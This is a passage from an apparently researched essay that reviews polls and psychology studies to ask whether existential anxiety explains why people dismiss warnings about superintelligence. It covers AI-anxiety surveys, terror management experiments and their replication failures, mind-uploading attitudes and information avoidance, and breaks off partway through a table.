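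Other polls suggest that worry about AI grew around September, but they don't show how much the warnings contributed. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a poll from 18 to 21 September in which 53 percent of Democrats, 45 percent of Independents and 29 percent of Republicans considered the risks of AI very serious. In Britain, an article published the same week was titled *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*. But Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) found in June, before Coxon became known, that Americans had been growing more concerned for years. Both surveys that measured AI's rank among political issues also came before September, so they can't show whether the warnings raised it.

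### What polls leave out

In a poll, unlike in most ordinary conversations, the interviewer chooses the subject, the respondent can't change it without being awkward, and nobody they know is listening. The same person might tell Quinnipiac that they are very concerned and then laugh when a friend brings up superintelligence at dinner, where they would have to defend the opinion or risk looking foolish. The polls therefore don't contradict the campaigners at PauseAI, who say that most people respond at first with ridicule or disbelief. To find out how common such reactions are, researchers would have to observe conversations. They could ask volunteers to raise AI extinction with some acquaintances and a less strange danger, such as a pandemic, with others, and count how often listeners in each group joked or changed the subject.

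It is also hard to know how sincere the answers are, since people can say they are "somewhat concerned" without having to act on it. Support for strict policies doesn't settle the question. Quinnipiac found that 86 percent of Americans would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, but Engagious found that people supported its six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. A person may favour safety rules for AI as they would for lifts, without fearing a catastrophe.

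Annenberg interviewed the same people twice, which allows a partial check on whether they chose their answers more or less at random. If they had, their answers in the two waves would be unrelated. On a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, the correlation was 0.64 for AI's expected effect on the country, compared with 0.56 for how much people had heard about AI. So people seem to have fairly settled views about AI in general, but Annenberg didn't ask about extinction, on which their views may be less firm.

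People who avoid the subject are the hardest to count, because they may also avoid questions about it. Pollsters can then group them with people who are simply unsure. In its February 2026 survey of 5,119 adults, Pew Research Center (2026) used "no answer" both for people who skipped a question online and for people who told a telephone interviewer that they didn't know how to answer. Pew counted unsure people separately only when "not sure" was one of the choices. Annenberg combined "don't know", "not sure" and refusals in one column. The results therefore can't always distinguish people who skipped a question out of fear from people who had no idea.

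Others may never take part because they dislike thinking about AI. Pollsters adjust their samples for characteristics such as age and education, but they can't adjust for that dislike. Pew reduces the problem by including its AI questions in a longer survey of a standing panel, so people don't sign up because of the subject. If a fifth of the public had refused to take part in Quinnipiac's poll because it was about AI, and all of them would have dismissed the danger, the share of all adults who were concerned would fall from 73 to 58 percent.

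## Does talk of advanced AI cause existential anxiety?

Existential anxiety can explain how people respond to talk of advanced AI only if such talk makes them uneasy, and a person can tell a pollster that AI might end humanity without feeling much about it.

Psychologists have measured "AI anxiety" for several years, but most of them mean something broader than existential anxiety. In *Artificial intelligence anxiety*, a review for psychiatrists, Jo (2026) defines it as fear, anxiety and stress that come from not sufficiently understanding or controlling what AI may do, and it is not a psychiatric diagnosis. Jo separates it from technostress, the strain of using technology, for example when work follows people home or systems keep changing. AI anxiety is about the nature of AI and where it is heading, so people who have never used a chatbot can have it.

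Jo describes five kinds of AI anxiety: fear of falling behind, of losing one's job or role, of living under systems that watch people and make decisions nobody can explain, of losing the boundary between humans and machines, and of catastrophe. Jo calls only the last existential, and mostly means fear for human survival. By Tillich's test, that is ordinary fear because it has an object. The unease that Tillich and Becker wrote about fits better under the fears about jobs and the human-machine boundary, for example in patients who believe they would be worthless without their work. Someone may therefore score high on AI anxiety without having any existential anxiety. One standard questionnaire, the Artificial Intelligence Anxiety Scale, covers learning to use AI, job loss, society's blind spots and humanlike machines, but has no separate section on death or meaning.

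### The Saudi survey

*Existential anxiety about artificial intelligence (AI)* (Alkhalifah, Bedaiwi and colleagues, 2024) asked people directly about dread. Between July and December 2023, the researchers circulated an English-language form on social media in Saudi Arabia, and 300 people completed it. They excluded anyone with a diagnosed mental illness. The form used an existing questionnaire of 13 yes-or-no statements based on Tillich's theory, such as "I often think about death, and this causes me anxiety." The researchers changed the questionnaire only by adding "In terms of recent Artificial intelligence development" to the start of every statement.

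They reported that 96 percent of participants had anxiety about death and 93 percent about meaninglessness. Each figure includes everyone who gave an anxious answer to at least one of the two statements on that topic. The results for each statement can be used to calculate the minimum number who gave an anxious answer to both.

| Concern | Anxious answer to at least one statement | Anxious answer to both statements |
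|---|---|---|
| Death | 96% | 56% |
| Condemnation | 93% | 71% |
| Meaninglessness | 93% | 70% |
| Guilt | 88% | 60% |
| Emptiness | 79% | 30% |

(The questionnaire has three statements about fate, on which 86 percent gave at least one anxious answer.)

Even the figures in the right-hand column are high, and one result behind them is hard to believe. In a deeply religious country, 82 percent of respondents answered "no" to "I know life has meaning". It seems more likely that people were confused by a sentence that began with AI and ended with the meaning of life, and many of them were probably reading it in a second language.

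The bigger problem is that the survey had no comparison group answering the same questions with AI left out, or replaced by climate change or tourism. People tend to report some dread when a researcher asks them about death. The survey does contain one accidental comparison. Nearly half of the participants (143) said they were not aware of recent developments such as ChatGPT. Their average score was 8.62 out of 13, almost the same as the 8.65 of the 65 who had tried the chatbot. Of those who were unaware, 97 percent reported anxiety about death, compared with 92 percent of those who had tried it. If news about AI were causing the dread, people who had missed the news should have felt less dread. They might have picked up fears of AI from films, but a simpler explanation is that the questionnaire measured how anxious they were in general.

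Fear of losing a job to AI had a much stronger link to the scores. People who strongly agreed that AI might soon replace them averaged 9.35, and the 26 who strongly disagreed averaged 5.85. Worrying about work may make people anxious about their existence, or generally anxious people may also worry about work.

Other comparisons in the survey are too weak to use. Alkhalifah and colleagues suggest that frequent use of AI reduces anxiety, but only two participants used it daily. They report an average score of 8.45 for single people in the text, but for married people in a table. About half of the participants came from health, science and engineering, so the sample doesn't represent non-specialists well. The researchers warn of a "potential psychological pandemic", but they have very little evidence for one. Their survey is an early sign that people will agree with bleak statements about existence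 when a form mentions AI, but it can't show that AI made anybody feel that way.

### Machine revolt, job loss and the singularity

A later survey separately measured fears that the Saudi questionnaire had combined. For *The social anatomy of AI anxiety*, Uğur and Dursun (2025), of Sakarya University in Türkiye, surveyed 1,151 adults online and on paper between July and October 2024. They used nine scales, each scored from 1 to 5. Seven measured kinds of anxiety or suspicion, and the other two measured confidence with technology and willingness to learn about AI.

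| What the scale measured | Average | AI users compared with non-users |
|---|---|---|
| General unease about AI | 3.70 | Higher (3.82 and 3.60) |
| Belief that people overlook AI's effects on society | 3.41 | Higher (3.50 and 3.32) |
| Suspicion of surveillance and misuse | 3.39 | Higher (3.50 and 3.29) |
| Fear of a machine revolt | 3.03 | No clear difference |
| Fear of job loss | 2.88 | Slightly higher (2.95 and 2.82), possibly by chance |
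| Fear or avoidance of new technology | 2.86 | No clear difference |
| Discomfort in dealing with AI | 2.79 | No clear difference |

Average fear of a machine revolt was almost exactly at the midpoint, but answers varied more on this scale than on any other, with some people clearly afraid and others not. The average was a little higher than for job loss, though this may only reflect the wording. People can easily agree that AI "may one day act against human control", one of the statements about revolt, without being afraid of it. Hayadan's *Dangers of the end of the world* describes a University of Zurich study of more than 10,000 people in Britain and the United States, who feared AI's present harms more than the end of humanity.

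In Uğur and Dursun's survey, AI users were slightly more anxious than non-users on three scales. Among users, those with six or more years of experience scored 0.6 points higher on anxiety about a machine revolt than those with a year or less, but this difference was no longer significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Users with four to five years of experience were more worried about job loss than beginners, and that difference remained significant after the correction.

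Studies of students suggest the opposite. In *Artificial intelligence literacy, artificial intelligence anxiety, and career optimism*, music students who understood AI better were less anxious about it, with a correlation of −0.32. *Artificial intelligence literacy, rather than artificial intelligence anxiety* reports a correlation of −0.25 among physiotherapy students. Using a tool is different from understanding it, which may explain part of the disagreement. The anxiety score for the music students also included anxiety about learning to use AI, which people who have already learned naturally have less of.

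Hardly any studies have measured fear of the singularity itself. *Beyond Fear and Feelings Toward Technological Singularity* (Coelho, Monteiro and colleagues, 2025) measured it in 159 Americans, 61 percent of whom had no programming skills. Their average agreement with seven statements, such as "I fear for future generations if the technological singularity comes to reality", was 3.38 out of 5. People without programming skills expected somewhat worse consequences from the singularity than programmers did, but were not significantly more afraid of it. The sample was too small to rule out a modest difference in fear, but the result doesn't support the idea that non-specialists find the subject especially frightening. Someone could also agree with the quoted statement without feeling uneasy about their own existence.

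The clearest descriptions of existential anxiety come from interviews. In *Effects of Large Language Model–Based Offerings on the Well-Being of Students*, one student asked, "If AI can do everything much, much better than what should I do?" Another said that humans were used to being the smartest on the planet and concluded, "We lost this one for good." One participant said they could not share these feelings with others. These students were in despair because they believed that machines would surpass them. However, they were talking about their own experience of ChatGPT, and a few interviews can't show how common such despair is.

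### What happens when people read about it

Experiments are better evidence of cause, because researchers can randomly assign what people read. *Exposure to the Concept of AI-Only Social Media (AOSM)* reports an experiment in which 170 Americans read one of two short articles. One described social media on which AI programs talk to each other without direct human involvement, and the other described uses of AI centred on people. Those who read about the AI-only platforms rated AI as a significantly greater existential threat, and their general anxiety about AI showed a similar pattern.

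The researchers ran the experiment soon after the launch of Moltbook, the first well-known platform of this kind, when few participants knew much about it. Blashki (2026), a doctor, writes in *‘I think I have AI anxiety’* that most people don't worry about an AI apocalypse every day, but that the fear surfaces during prominent stories such as the one about Moltbook. The remoteness explanation predicts roughly this pattern.

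Heavy users of AI accounted for most of the effect in the experiment. This counts against the anxiety explanation, which is supposed to apply to people with little interest in technology. Such people may have found an article about chattering programs too strange or too dull to be disturbing. But dividing 170 people by both article and AI use leaves small groups, so the difference between heavy and light users needs to be replicated. The comparison article, which was about AI serving people, may also have reassured its readers. Without a group that read nothing about AI, it's hard to tell how much of the difference between the two articles' effects came from alarm and how much from reassurance.

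*Understanding AI Anxiety in the Workplace*, by a second team, reports that in a randomised experiment with 314 people, stories in which AI had control over humans increased anxiety about losing a job to AI. The size of the effect depended on how useful people considered AI, but not on how easy they found it to use. The effect remained when the researchers allowed for differences in how people regarded themselves and their abilities. In a separate survey of 1,189 people, those who thought AI had more control over humans were also more anxious about their jobs, though a survey can't show which came first.

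A few minutes of reading can make AI seem more dangerous and jobs less secure, much as Menon and Zhang found with their forecasts of automation. Neither of these newer experiments measured unease about death or meaning, so they did not test whether talk of superintelligence also unsettles people about their own mortality or worth.

### Who is more anxious

Anxious people seem to dislike the prospect of advanced AI more than others do. Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano studied 402 Americans for *P(doom) versus AI optimism* ("P(doom)" is AI slang for the probability of catastrophe). *Most Americans don't fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that they collected the answers in June 2023, after half of the participants had talked to a chatbot for at least ten minutes. Most people disagreed with statements such as "I worry that AI will take over the world".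 People who were lonelier or had more neuroticism (a tendency towards worry and low mood) took a less favourable view of AI's large-scale impact, while people who were agreeable, socially confident or familiar with technology took a more favourable one. *Nursing Students' Personality Traits and Their Attitude toward Artificial Intelligence* reports the same link with neuroticism among nursing students in Saudi Arabia.

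These results count somewhat against the anxiety explanation, because the people most prone to anxiety were not the ones who insisted that AI was harmless. But neuroticism covers worry about anything from exams to illness, and people who worry a lot about exams may not think much about death.

*God or the Machine?* (2026) found that more religious people were more anxious about AI in a nationally representative sample of 1,021 Chileans. In a second study, of 411 religious Americans, the more religious participants saw AI as more of a threat. The paper tested three possible reasons: less progressive moral views, belief that God created humans in his image, and dislike of "playing God". It concluded that the link may come from group identity and moral objections to interfering with nature, neither of which is a fear of dying.

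Other studies make it doubtful that religion has a single effect. Coelho and colleagues found that religious people expected worse consequences from the singularity but were not significantly more afraid of it. Fel and Kozak (2025) found that Christians had moderate and slightly positive emotions about AI, while non-believers had the most intense and varied emotions. *Research Suggests Thinking About God Makes People More Likely to Trust AI*, from Duke's Fuqua School of Business, describes eight experiments in which thinking about God made people more willing to accept AI recommendations, such as those for films, dental treatments and romantic partners. These experiments don't contradict the results from Chile, because someone can accept a film recommendation from a machine and still be troubled by the thought of a machine with a mind.

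### From anxiety to dismissal

Most studies of AI anxiety measure how anxious people are, but not what they do next. In her clinical advice, Jo describes some patients who avoid AI tools and information about AI, and others who repeatedly search for news about it and become more anxious. Psychiatrists see people whose anxiety has become a problem, so her account doesn't show which reaction is more common in the general public.

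People who are anxious about AI may also be curious about it. In Uğur and Dursun's data, people with more general anxiety about AI tended to be more willing to learn about it, with a correlation of 0.61. After adjusting for other answers, however, the researchers found that more willing people were less anxious, and concluded that willingness to learn reduces anxiety. The two results are hard to reconcile, because the researchers also report that the factors they adjusted for overlapped very little. Willingness to learn about AI could also mean wanting to write better prompts, which a person can do while avoiding the subject of superintelligence.

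*On pessimism aversion in the context of artificial intelligence* (2025) examined something closer to dismissal in a study of 543 people in several countries. It defines "AI pessimism aversion" as an overly optimistic view of AI's benefits that neglects its dangers. People who felt in control of their own lives had more positive attitudes to AI, and pessimism aversion accounted for part of this link. Pessimism aversion was more or less unrelated to a general dislike of risk. A follower of Becker might say that feeling in control is a defence, but confident people may just expect things to turn out well. The pessimism aversion scale also overlapped strongly with ordinary positive and negative attitudes to AI, so it may mostly have measured whether people liked AI. The study measured dislike of risk but not anxiety, so it could not test whether existential anxiety explains these responses.

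Meier, Fragnière and Dubosson (2026), in *Risk Denial in the Age of AI*, looked for denial in interviews with 13 people from finance, technology, public administration and other fields. They asked participants to imagine a massive cyberattack that disrupted essential services, and measured their attitudes to AI before and after. Many participants felt powerless and regarded the rise of AI as inevitable. The researchers suggest that people accept AI passively because they are emotionally distant from the risks and have grown used to them. But believing that nobody can stop AI is not the same as denying that it is dangerous. The researchers call their findings preliminary because they had no control group and chose frightening scenarios to provoke defensive reactions.

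*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey in a more natural setting, a talk at Harvard in March 2026. The survey measured the audience's beliefs about the risk, their confidence in those beliefs and the priority they gave to reducing it. Such a survey can show whether people change their minds after hearing the arguments, but not whether anxiety played a part. People who dislike the subject are also unlikely to attend such a talk.

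Research on ordinary news comes closer to the design needed to test the anxiety explanation. *Anxiety's Effect on News Seeking and Avoiding* had 516 people read a news story in February 2021 and then report whether they intended to seek out or avoid another. It also measured their chronic anxiety. A similar study could make the first story about superintelligence and measure readers' unease about death and meaning before and after they read it. That could show whether the people the story disturbed were the ones who turned down a second. None of the AI studies described here did this.

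## Do thoughts of death make people reject ideas?

Talk of superintelligence may make people uneasy, but the AI studies did not test whether that unease makes them reject the idea, as the anxiety explanation requires. Psychologists have, however, run hundreds of experiments on what people do after thinking about their own death. Most of these test terror management theory, which holds that people cling to cultural beliefs and self-esteem partly to control their fear of death.

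A group of psychologists turned Becker's argument into predictions when they proposed the theory in 1986. If culture keeps the fear of death down, people who have just thought about dying should hold to their culture more firmly and be harsher on anyone who attacks it. Treger, Benau and Timko (2023), in *Not so terrifying after all*, explain that self-esteem protects people in a similar way, because it comes from living up to the culture's standards. Close relationships are the theory's third protection against the fear of death.

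### A standard experiment

Researchers randomly divide people into two groups. People in the first group describe the emotions they feel when they think about their own death, then write what they think will happen to them as they physically die. Psychologists call both this procedure and the state it produces mortality salience. The second group answers the same questions about dental pain. Dental pain is unpleasant but doesn't usually make people think about death, so a difference between the groups is unlikely to come from discomfort alone.

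Everyone then spends a few minutes on a dull task, such as reading a short passage and guessing whether a man or a woman wrote it. Finally they read an essay, supposedly by an immigrant, that criticises the United States, and rate how much they like the author and agree with the essay. In another common version, they set bail of up to $1,000 for someone arrested for prostitution. The theory predicts that Americans who wrote about death will like the essay less and set higher bail.

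These experiments bear on the singularity only indirectly. They use an essay whose ideas people can reject, but the essay insults the reader's country and has nothing to do with dying. A person who dismisses the singularity out of fear is rejecting the same idea that frightened them, which the standard experiment doesn't test.

### Immediate and delayed defences

According to the theory, people defend themselves against thoughts of death in two ways. *When You Become a Superman*, a study of whether hidden reminders of death make men exert more physical force, describes both. People who are consciously thinking about death try to suppress the thought or tell themselves that death is a long way off. Once they stop consciously thinking about death, they defend their culture's beliefs or try to raise their self-esteem.

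Treger and colleagues report that the immediate defence is supposed to give way after about two to six minutes, when people run out of the mental effort needed to suppress thoughts of death. The experiments therefore include a dull task as a distraction. *Reminders of Mortality*, a study of brain activity, notes that the theory predicts no effect on cultural beliefs without one.

| | Immediate defence | Delayed defence |
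|---|---|---|
| When it happens | While the person is consciously thinking about death | After the thought has left conscious attention |
| What the person does | Pushes the thought away, or decides that the danger is distant | Defends cultural beliefs, or seeks self-esteem |
| What it might look like after talk of superintelligence | "That's a hundred years off. How's your mother?" | Insisting the next day that no machine could ever replace a good teacher |

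Someone who laughs or changes the subject within seconds would be using the first kind of defence. The Nobel laureate who told Kurzweil that self-replicating devices were a hundred years away may have been using it too. But most experiments measure the second kind. *Perceived Mortality and Perceived Morality* notes that the reactions researchers usually observe, such as defending one's own worldview, are delayed. Even if these experiments had all worked, they would provide little evidence about how people react in the first ten seconds of a conversation.

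However, according to the theory, people who are reminded of death without noticing skip the immediate defence and go straight to the second. A quick laugh could therefore be either kind of defence. To tell which, researchers would have to check whether death was on the listener's mind.

### From 277 experiments to more than 600

For years the evidence looked strong. A 2010 meta-analysis, which Treger and colleagues summarise, combined 277 experiments and found an average correlation of 0.35 between writing about death and the predicted reaction. About 70 percent of the time, a randomly chosen person who had written about death would show a stronger reaction than a randomly chosen person who hadn't. This is a big effect for a few minutes of writing. It was slightly bigger among Americans and students. In some samples of older adults it shrank or even reversed, which is hard to reconcile with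 a theory about a universal fear.

Most of the experiments were small, however. Chen and colleagues, who later reviewed the whole literature, found an average of only about 28 people per group. Suppose the true difference between the groups is 0.36 standard deviations, about half the 2010 average. (A standard deviation measures how much people's answers normally vary.) A study with 28 people in each group can reach statistical significance only if it finds a difference of at least 0.54, which will happen about a quarter of the time. If journals publish only the significant results, every published result will overstate the true effect by at least half, and a meta-analysis that averages those results will overstate it too.

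One remedy is to run large new experiments and publish the results whatever they are. *Many Labs 4* (Klein, Vitiello and Ratliff, 2019) describes one such project, in which 21 American laboratories repeated a well-known 1994 experiment on more than 2,200 people. The organisers wanted to know whether replications succeed more often when the original researchers help, so they looked for an effect that was probably real but might need expert handling. Half of the laboratories, chosen at random, worked out the details for themselves, while the other half followed a procedure based on extensive advice from several of the original authors. Neither half found that thinking about death made people more defensive of the United States. The organisers called this "the worst possible outcome", because without an effect they couldn't measure how much expert help matters.

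Researchers make many choices when they analyse data, such as which participants to leave out, and different choices might have produced the effect. In *A Bayesian Multiverse Analysis of Many Labs 4*, Haaf, Hoogeveen and colleagues (2020) reran the analysis under many combinations of such choices, and most of the results counted against the effect. In *Mortality salience effects fail to replicate in traditional and novel measures*, Sætrevik and Sjåstad looked for an effect on patriotism in 101 Norwegians in a laboratory and 784 Americans online, and did not find one.

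Treger and colleagues also planned to build on the standard effect rather than replicate it, for example by testing whether a need to belong explains it, but the effect never appeared in their five studies. In the first study, people who wrote about death gave the anti-American essay an average rating of 3.55 out of 7, and the others gave it 3.56. The differences in bail in the first two studies were in opposite directions, and neither was significant. When the researchers pooled all five studies, the average effect did not differ significantly from zero.

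Their first study also tested a topic much closer to the singularity. Forty-seven of its 203 participants wrote about the sudden end of all human life, which the researchers had expected to make people as defensive as writing about their own deaths. On the main measures, these participants did not differ significantly from those who wrote about dental pain or about losing all their friends and family, though 47 people are too few to rule out a modest effect. In one further analysis that took age into account, they judged the essay's author more harshly than did people who had written about their own deaths. That result was barely significant, and the researchers ran so many analyses that one or two were likely to reach significance by chance.

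In the second study, Treger and colleagues also asked people how afraid they felt after the distraction. Those who had written about death averaged 1.66 on a seven-point scale, compared with 1.99 for those who had written about dental pain, a difference small enough to be chance. Defenders of the theory would expect this, since they think the defence starts before people feel any fear. But it means these experiments can't show people becoming frightened and then rejecting an idea to calm themselves, as the anxiety explanation describes.

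### Correcting for missing studies

*Managing the terror of publication bias* (Chen, Benjamin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest review so far, covering between 643 and 825 studies, depending on the method. Before any correction, the studies show a clear effect. The review then uses several statistical methods to estimate what the effect would be if researchers had published everything.

One of these methods, a selection model, estimates how many unsuccessful studies are missing and what the average effect would be if they were included. Its estimate was 0.36 standard deviations, equivalent to a correlation of 0.18, or about half the 2010 figure. Another method uses the fact that small studies need large effects to reach significance. It draws a line through the results from the smallest studies to the largest and extends it to an imaginary study with no sampling error. This gave an effect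 of −0.11, which is small and in the opposite direction from the theory's prediction. Chen and colleagues warn that this method can underestimate the effect when researchers have tried several analyses and reported the one that worked, which they think probably happened here.

They concluded that at least some of the studies detected a real effect, but that most were too small and many individual findings may be spurious. The effects also seemed to vary widely. In the selection model, 95 percent of the true effects lay between −1.05 and 1.77 standard deviations, so a reminder of death might have a very large effect in one experiment and a large effect opposite to the predicted one in another. They advised anyone planning a replication to assume a correlation of 0.18 and follow expert guidance closely.

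Ulrich Schimmack, a University of Toronto psychologist who helped develop one of the methods they used, thinks this is far too generous. In a blog post, *R.I.P Terror Management* (2025), he argued that more than 800 significant results provide no credible evidence for the theory. In a more formal analysis, *An Average Power Primer* (2026), Soto and Schimmack estimated that studies in this field, including unpublished ones, had on average only an 8 percent chance of producing a significant result. Pure chance would produce one 5 percent of the time, and their margin of error included 5 percent, so they could not rule out that every published finding was a fluke.

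That doesn't show that they are all flukes. The same analysis estimated that if researchers exactly repeated the studies that had worked, about 19 percent would work again. The margin of error ran from 12 to 25 percent, well above the 5 percent expected if all were flukes. Soto and Schimmack acknowledge this, and also that their data contained only significant results, which may exaggerate how many failures are missing.

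In a later post, *Managing the Terror of Meta-Analyses*, Schimmack says that Chen and colleagues made a more basic mistake by entering some F statistics as t statistics. In a simple comparison of two groups, F is the square of t, so a study with a t of 3 would be entered as a 9 and its effect would seem three times its real size. When he used a second set of figures, which the same team had coded correctly, the average effect fell to between 0.12 and 0.17 standard deviations, and most of the huge variation between studies disappeared.

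| Estimate | Difference between groups, in standard deviations | How often a person who wrote about death reacts more strongly than one who didn't |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 average, uncorrected | 0.75 | 70% |
| 2025 selection model | 0.36 | 60% |
| 2025 line through small and large studies | −0.11 | 47% |
| Schimmack's two estimates from the second set of figures | 0.12 and 0.17 | 53% and 55% |

(The last column assumes that answers in both groups follow a bell curve, and 50 percent would mean no effect.)

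If Schimmack is right about the coding, the lower figures are the best available. They wouldn't justify abandoning the whole literature, as he wishes, because his estimate of 0.12 has a margin of error of 0.02 to 0.19, which just excludes zero. But an effect that small could explain very little about why people dismiss the singularity. If each person who had thought about death were paired at random with someone who hadn't, the first would be the more defensive in about 54 of 100 pairs.

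### The reply on method

Defenders of the theory say that the failed replications didn't create the right conditions. Klein's team collected its data between September 2016 and May 2017, before and after Donald Trump's election. At least one of the original authors said beforehand that they would not run the study then, presumably because Americans' feelings about their country were so unsettled. Chen and colleagues add that the effects in Klein's project were slightly larger in the laboratories that took expert advice, although Klein and colleagues found no real difference between those laboratories and the others.

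Treger and colleagues say they are not challenging the theory, and they discuss other reasons the effect may fail to appear. Subtle reminders of death that people experience seem to work better than blunt ones that invite calm reasoning, and stronger reminders may need a longer distraction. People recruited online for the team's first two studies earned 35 cents each, so some may have given death little thought. Culture may also matter, since several teams found weak or no effects in East Asia.

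These are reasonable points, and some of them came from earlier failures that led researchers to improve their methods. But they are less helpful to the anxiety explanation. If the effect appears only with a subtle reminder of death, a distraction of the right length and a calm election season, we shouldn't expect it to appear reliably in casual conversation, where someone talking about superintelligence and human extinction is unlikely to be subtle.

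A real delayed defence should make people defend whatever they already believe, so it might not turn them against the singularity. A churchgoer who thinks God made humans unique might become more hostile to the idea of thinking machines, while a follower of Kurzweil, reminded of death in the same way, should become more devoted to the singularity. The people around them may matter too. *Do Salient Social Norms Moderate Mortality Salience Effects*, a meta-analysis of experiments that reminded people of both death and a social norm, found a small-to-medium combined effect across 64 comparisons. If that holds up, thinking about death makes people follow the norm they have in mind. They might laugh harder at talk of superintelligence in an office where everyone laughs at it, or worry more where everyone is worried. The anxiety explanation would then depend partly on social proof.

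### When people are thinking about death

Researchers can measure how readily death comes to mind instead of how people defend themselves. They ask people to fill in the missing letters in a list of words, some of which can become either a death-related word or a harmless one. For instance, COFF _ _ can become *coffin* or *coffee*, and SK _ _ L can become *skull* or *skill*. People who have death on their minds should form more of the death-related words.

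In *Registered Replication Report*, Rife, Lambert and colleagues (2025) used this test with 3,447 students in 22 laboratories across 11 countries. They published their plan before collecting data. The students wrote about either their own death or dental pain. Half then went straight to a word test, and the rest first read a news article about a renovated hotel and answered questions about it. Some took the test with missing letters, and the others made words from jumbled letters, as in the 2012 experiment they were repeating.

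Writing about death brought death to mind. On the missing-letter test, where six words could be completed as death-related words, people who had written about death produced on average 0.17 more of them than people who had written about dental pain, or about one extra word for every six people. Among people who had written about death, those who took the test immediately produced 0.20 more death-related words than those who read about the hotel first. The test with jumbled letters gave smaller differences in the same directions.

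The second result is a problem for the theory. Its supporters had noticed that reminders of death often affected cultural beliefs only after a delay. They explained this by saying that people suppress thoughts of death at first, and that the thoughts return once the effort lapses. If so, people should produce few words related to death immediately after the reminder and more a few minutes later. Rife and colleagues found the reverse. People thought about death most at the start and less after reading an article about a hotel, as they would with any other subject. *Implications of the Death-Thought-Suppression-and-Rebound Assumption*, a commentary on the result, criticises supporters for adding the idea of suppression only afterwards, to explain their findings. It warns that ignoring the contradiction would be a step towards "degenerative science".

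In contrast, an earlier meta-analysis from 2015 concluded that longer delays made thoughts of death more accessible, but it relied on published studies, which have the problems described above. Rife and colleagues had a much larger sample and a plan they couldn't change without disclosing it. However, all of their participants were students, and few of the laboratories found a clear difference between writing about death and writing about dental pain.

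This matters more for the singularity than the arguments over patriotic essays do, because people who abruptly change the subject are supposedly pushing away thoughts of death. If people could do that quickly and well, words like "coffin" should have come to mind less often just after they wrote about their own deaths. There are two reasons for caution. The students had to keep writing about death until they finished the task, whereas someone in a conversation can change the subject. People can also deny that they are in danger while still thinking about death, as someone who says "not in my lifetime" may be doing. The word test measures only whether people are thinking about death, so it cannot show whether they have decided it is far away.

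Rife and colleagues suggest two ways to reconcile their success with the failures of other teams. A writing task may bring death to mind without making people defend their culture. Or it may make them do so only when thoughts of death are much stronger than one extra death-related word for every six people would indicate, in which case the usual method may be too weak to test the theory. They also raise the possibility that the effect isn't specific to death, since writing about almost anything makes related words come to mind more easily, so they suggest comparing death with other topics.

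### Mind uploading

The closest research to the singularity is on attitudes to mind uploading, a hypothetical technology for transferring a person's mind to a computer, which is part of Kurzweil's hopeful version of the singularity. Laakasuo, Drosinou and colleagues ran four studies with 952 people in all for *What makes people approve or condemn mind upload technology* (2018). Participants read a story about a scientist who puts tiny machines into his body, which replace his brain cells one at a time and copy what each cell does to a computer. When they finish, his body collapses and he wakes up inside the computer. The participants then judged whether he had acted well.

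In one of the four studies, 221 people in Finland first answered questions about how much death worried them. Those who were more anxious about death approved of the scientist slightly more, by about 0.15 points for each extra point of anxiety, with both measured on seven-point scales. When the researchers accounted for how easily people felt disgust, the figure fell to 0.11 and they could no longer rule out zero. Familiarity with science fiction was a stronger predictor of approval, and people who valued purity or were more easily disgusted by sexual matters disapproved more.

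Laakasuo and other researchers later surveyed 1,007 people for *Would you exchange your soul for immortality* (2023). This time they asked what people thought happens after death, instead of measuring their anxiety about it.

| Belief about life after death | Number of people | Average approval of the scientist (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| There is none | 298 | 4.58 |
| Completely unsure | 369 | 4.21 |
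| The soul or personality survives in some form | 340 | 3.91 |

Believers therefore approved less than the rest, but on average they were close to neutral rather than hostile. Whatever they believed about an afterlife, people who felt more strongly that their lives mattered also approved less (a correlation of −0.19).

The Finns who were anxious about death approved of the scientist slightly more, which doesn't support the simple claim that death anxiety makes people reject strange ideas about the future. Becker's followers could more plausibly predict that people who fear death favour whatever offers them survival. An atheist who is afraid of dying has good reason to like the idea of waking up inside a computer. Someone who expects to go to heaven doesn't need the computer, and someone who feels that their life already matters may not need it much either. The 2023 paper describes an earlier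 experiment that fits this prediction. The prospect of living longer through technology made atheists less afraid of death, but the prospect of a surviving soul did not.

People who believe in souls may think that the scientist's soul didn't enter the computer and that he simply killed himself, which could explain the afterlife result without fear. Both studies also asked whether he had done the right thing, not whether anyone could ever do what he did, so a person could admire him and still think the story was nonsense.

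Someone who is afraid of dying may find relief in believing in mind uploading and in doubting predictions of extinction. Fear should therefore push the same person towards Kurzweil's forecast and away from Yudkowsky's, even though both depend on machines becoming far more intelligent than people. Researchers could test this by telling half of a group that superintelligence will probably cure ageing by 2045 and the other half that it will probably kill everyone by then, and asking both halves how likely superintelligence is by that date. If fear is responsible, people who were already anxious about death should rate it as more likely than calmer people do in the half told about a cure, and as less likely in the half told about extinction.

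Nobody seems to have tested whether thoughts of death make people reject the idea of a singularity, and the evidence on other threats weighs against the anxiety explanation. In Treger's study, participants who imagined the end of humanity were no more defensive than those who imagined a toothache. In Fiske's review, the fear of dying didn't seem to make people less anxious about nuclear war.

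## Do frightening messages make people turn away?

People can turn away from a frightening subject without rejecting any claim about it. James Watson, who helped discover the structure of DNA, had his genome sequenced but asked not to see the result for a gene linked to Alzheimer's disease, though he obviously didn't doubt that the disease existed. Psychologists call this information avoidance, which means choosing not to learn something that is available and could be useful. It might explain why a listener changes the subject when superintelligence comes up. It explains ridicule less well, because people can avoid learning about something without mocking it.

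### Not wanting to know

*Behavioral Obligation and Information Avoidance* argues that people who avoid information fear the consequences of knowing it. The information may change what they believe, make them feel bad, or oblige them to do something they don't want to do. A mother who accepts that AI could end humanity may have to give up the belief that her children will grow old. She may feel dread, or she may feel that she ought to write letters and go to meetings. She could want to avoid that obligation without feeling any dread, much as people cross the road to avoid a charity collector.

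People also avoid information that has nothing to do with death. The Psychologist describes research in which people said whether they would want to know things such as their risk of a disease, how an investment they had passed up was doing, or how well a speech they gave had really gone. On average, they said they would probably or definitely not want to know in 32 percent of cases.

The most thorough figures come from medicine. Offer, Oglanova and colleagues (2025) combined 92 studies and six survey datasets, with 564,497 participants in 25 countries, in *Prevalence and predictors of medical information avoidance*. They found that about 30 percent of people avoided medical information or were likely to.

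| Condition | Estimated share who avoid information | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 24% | 13–36% |
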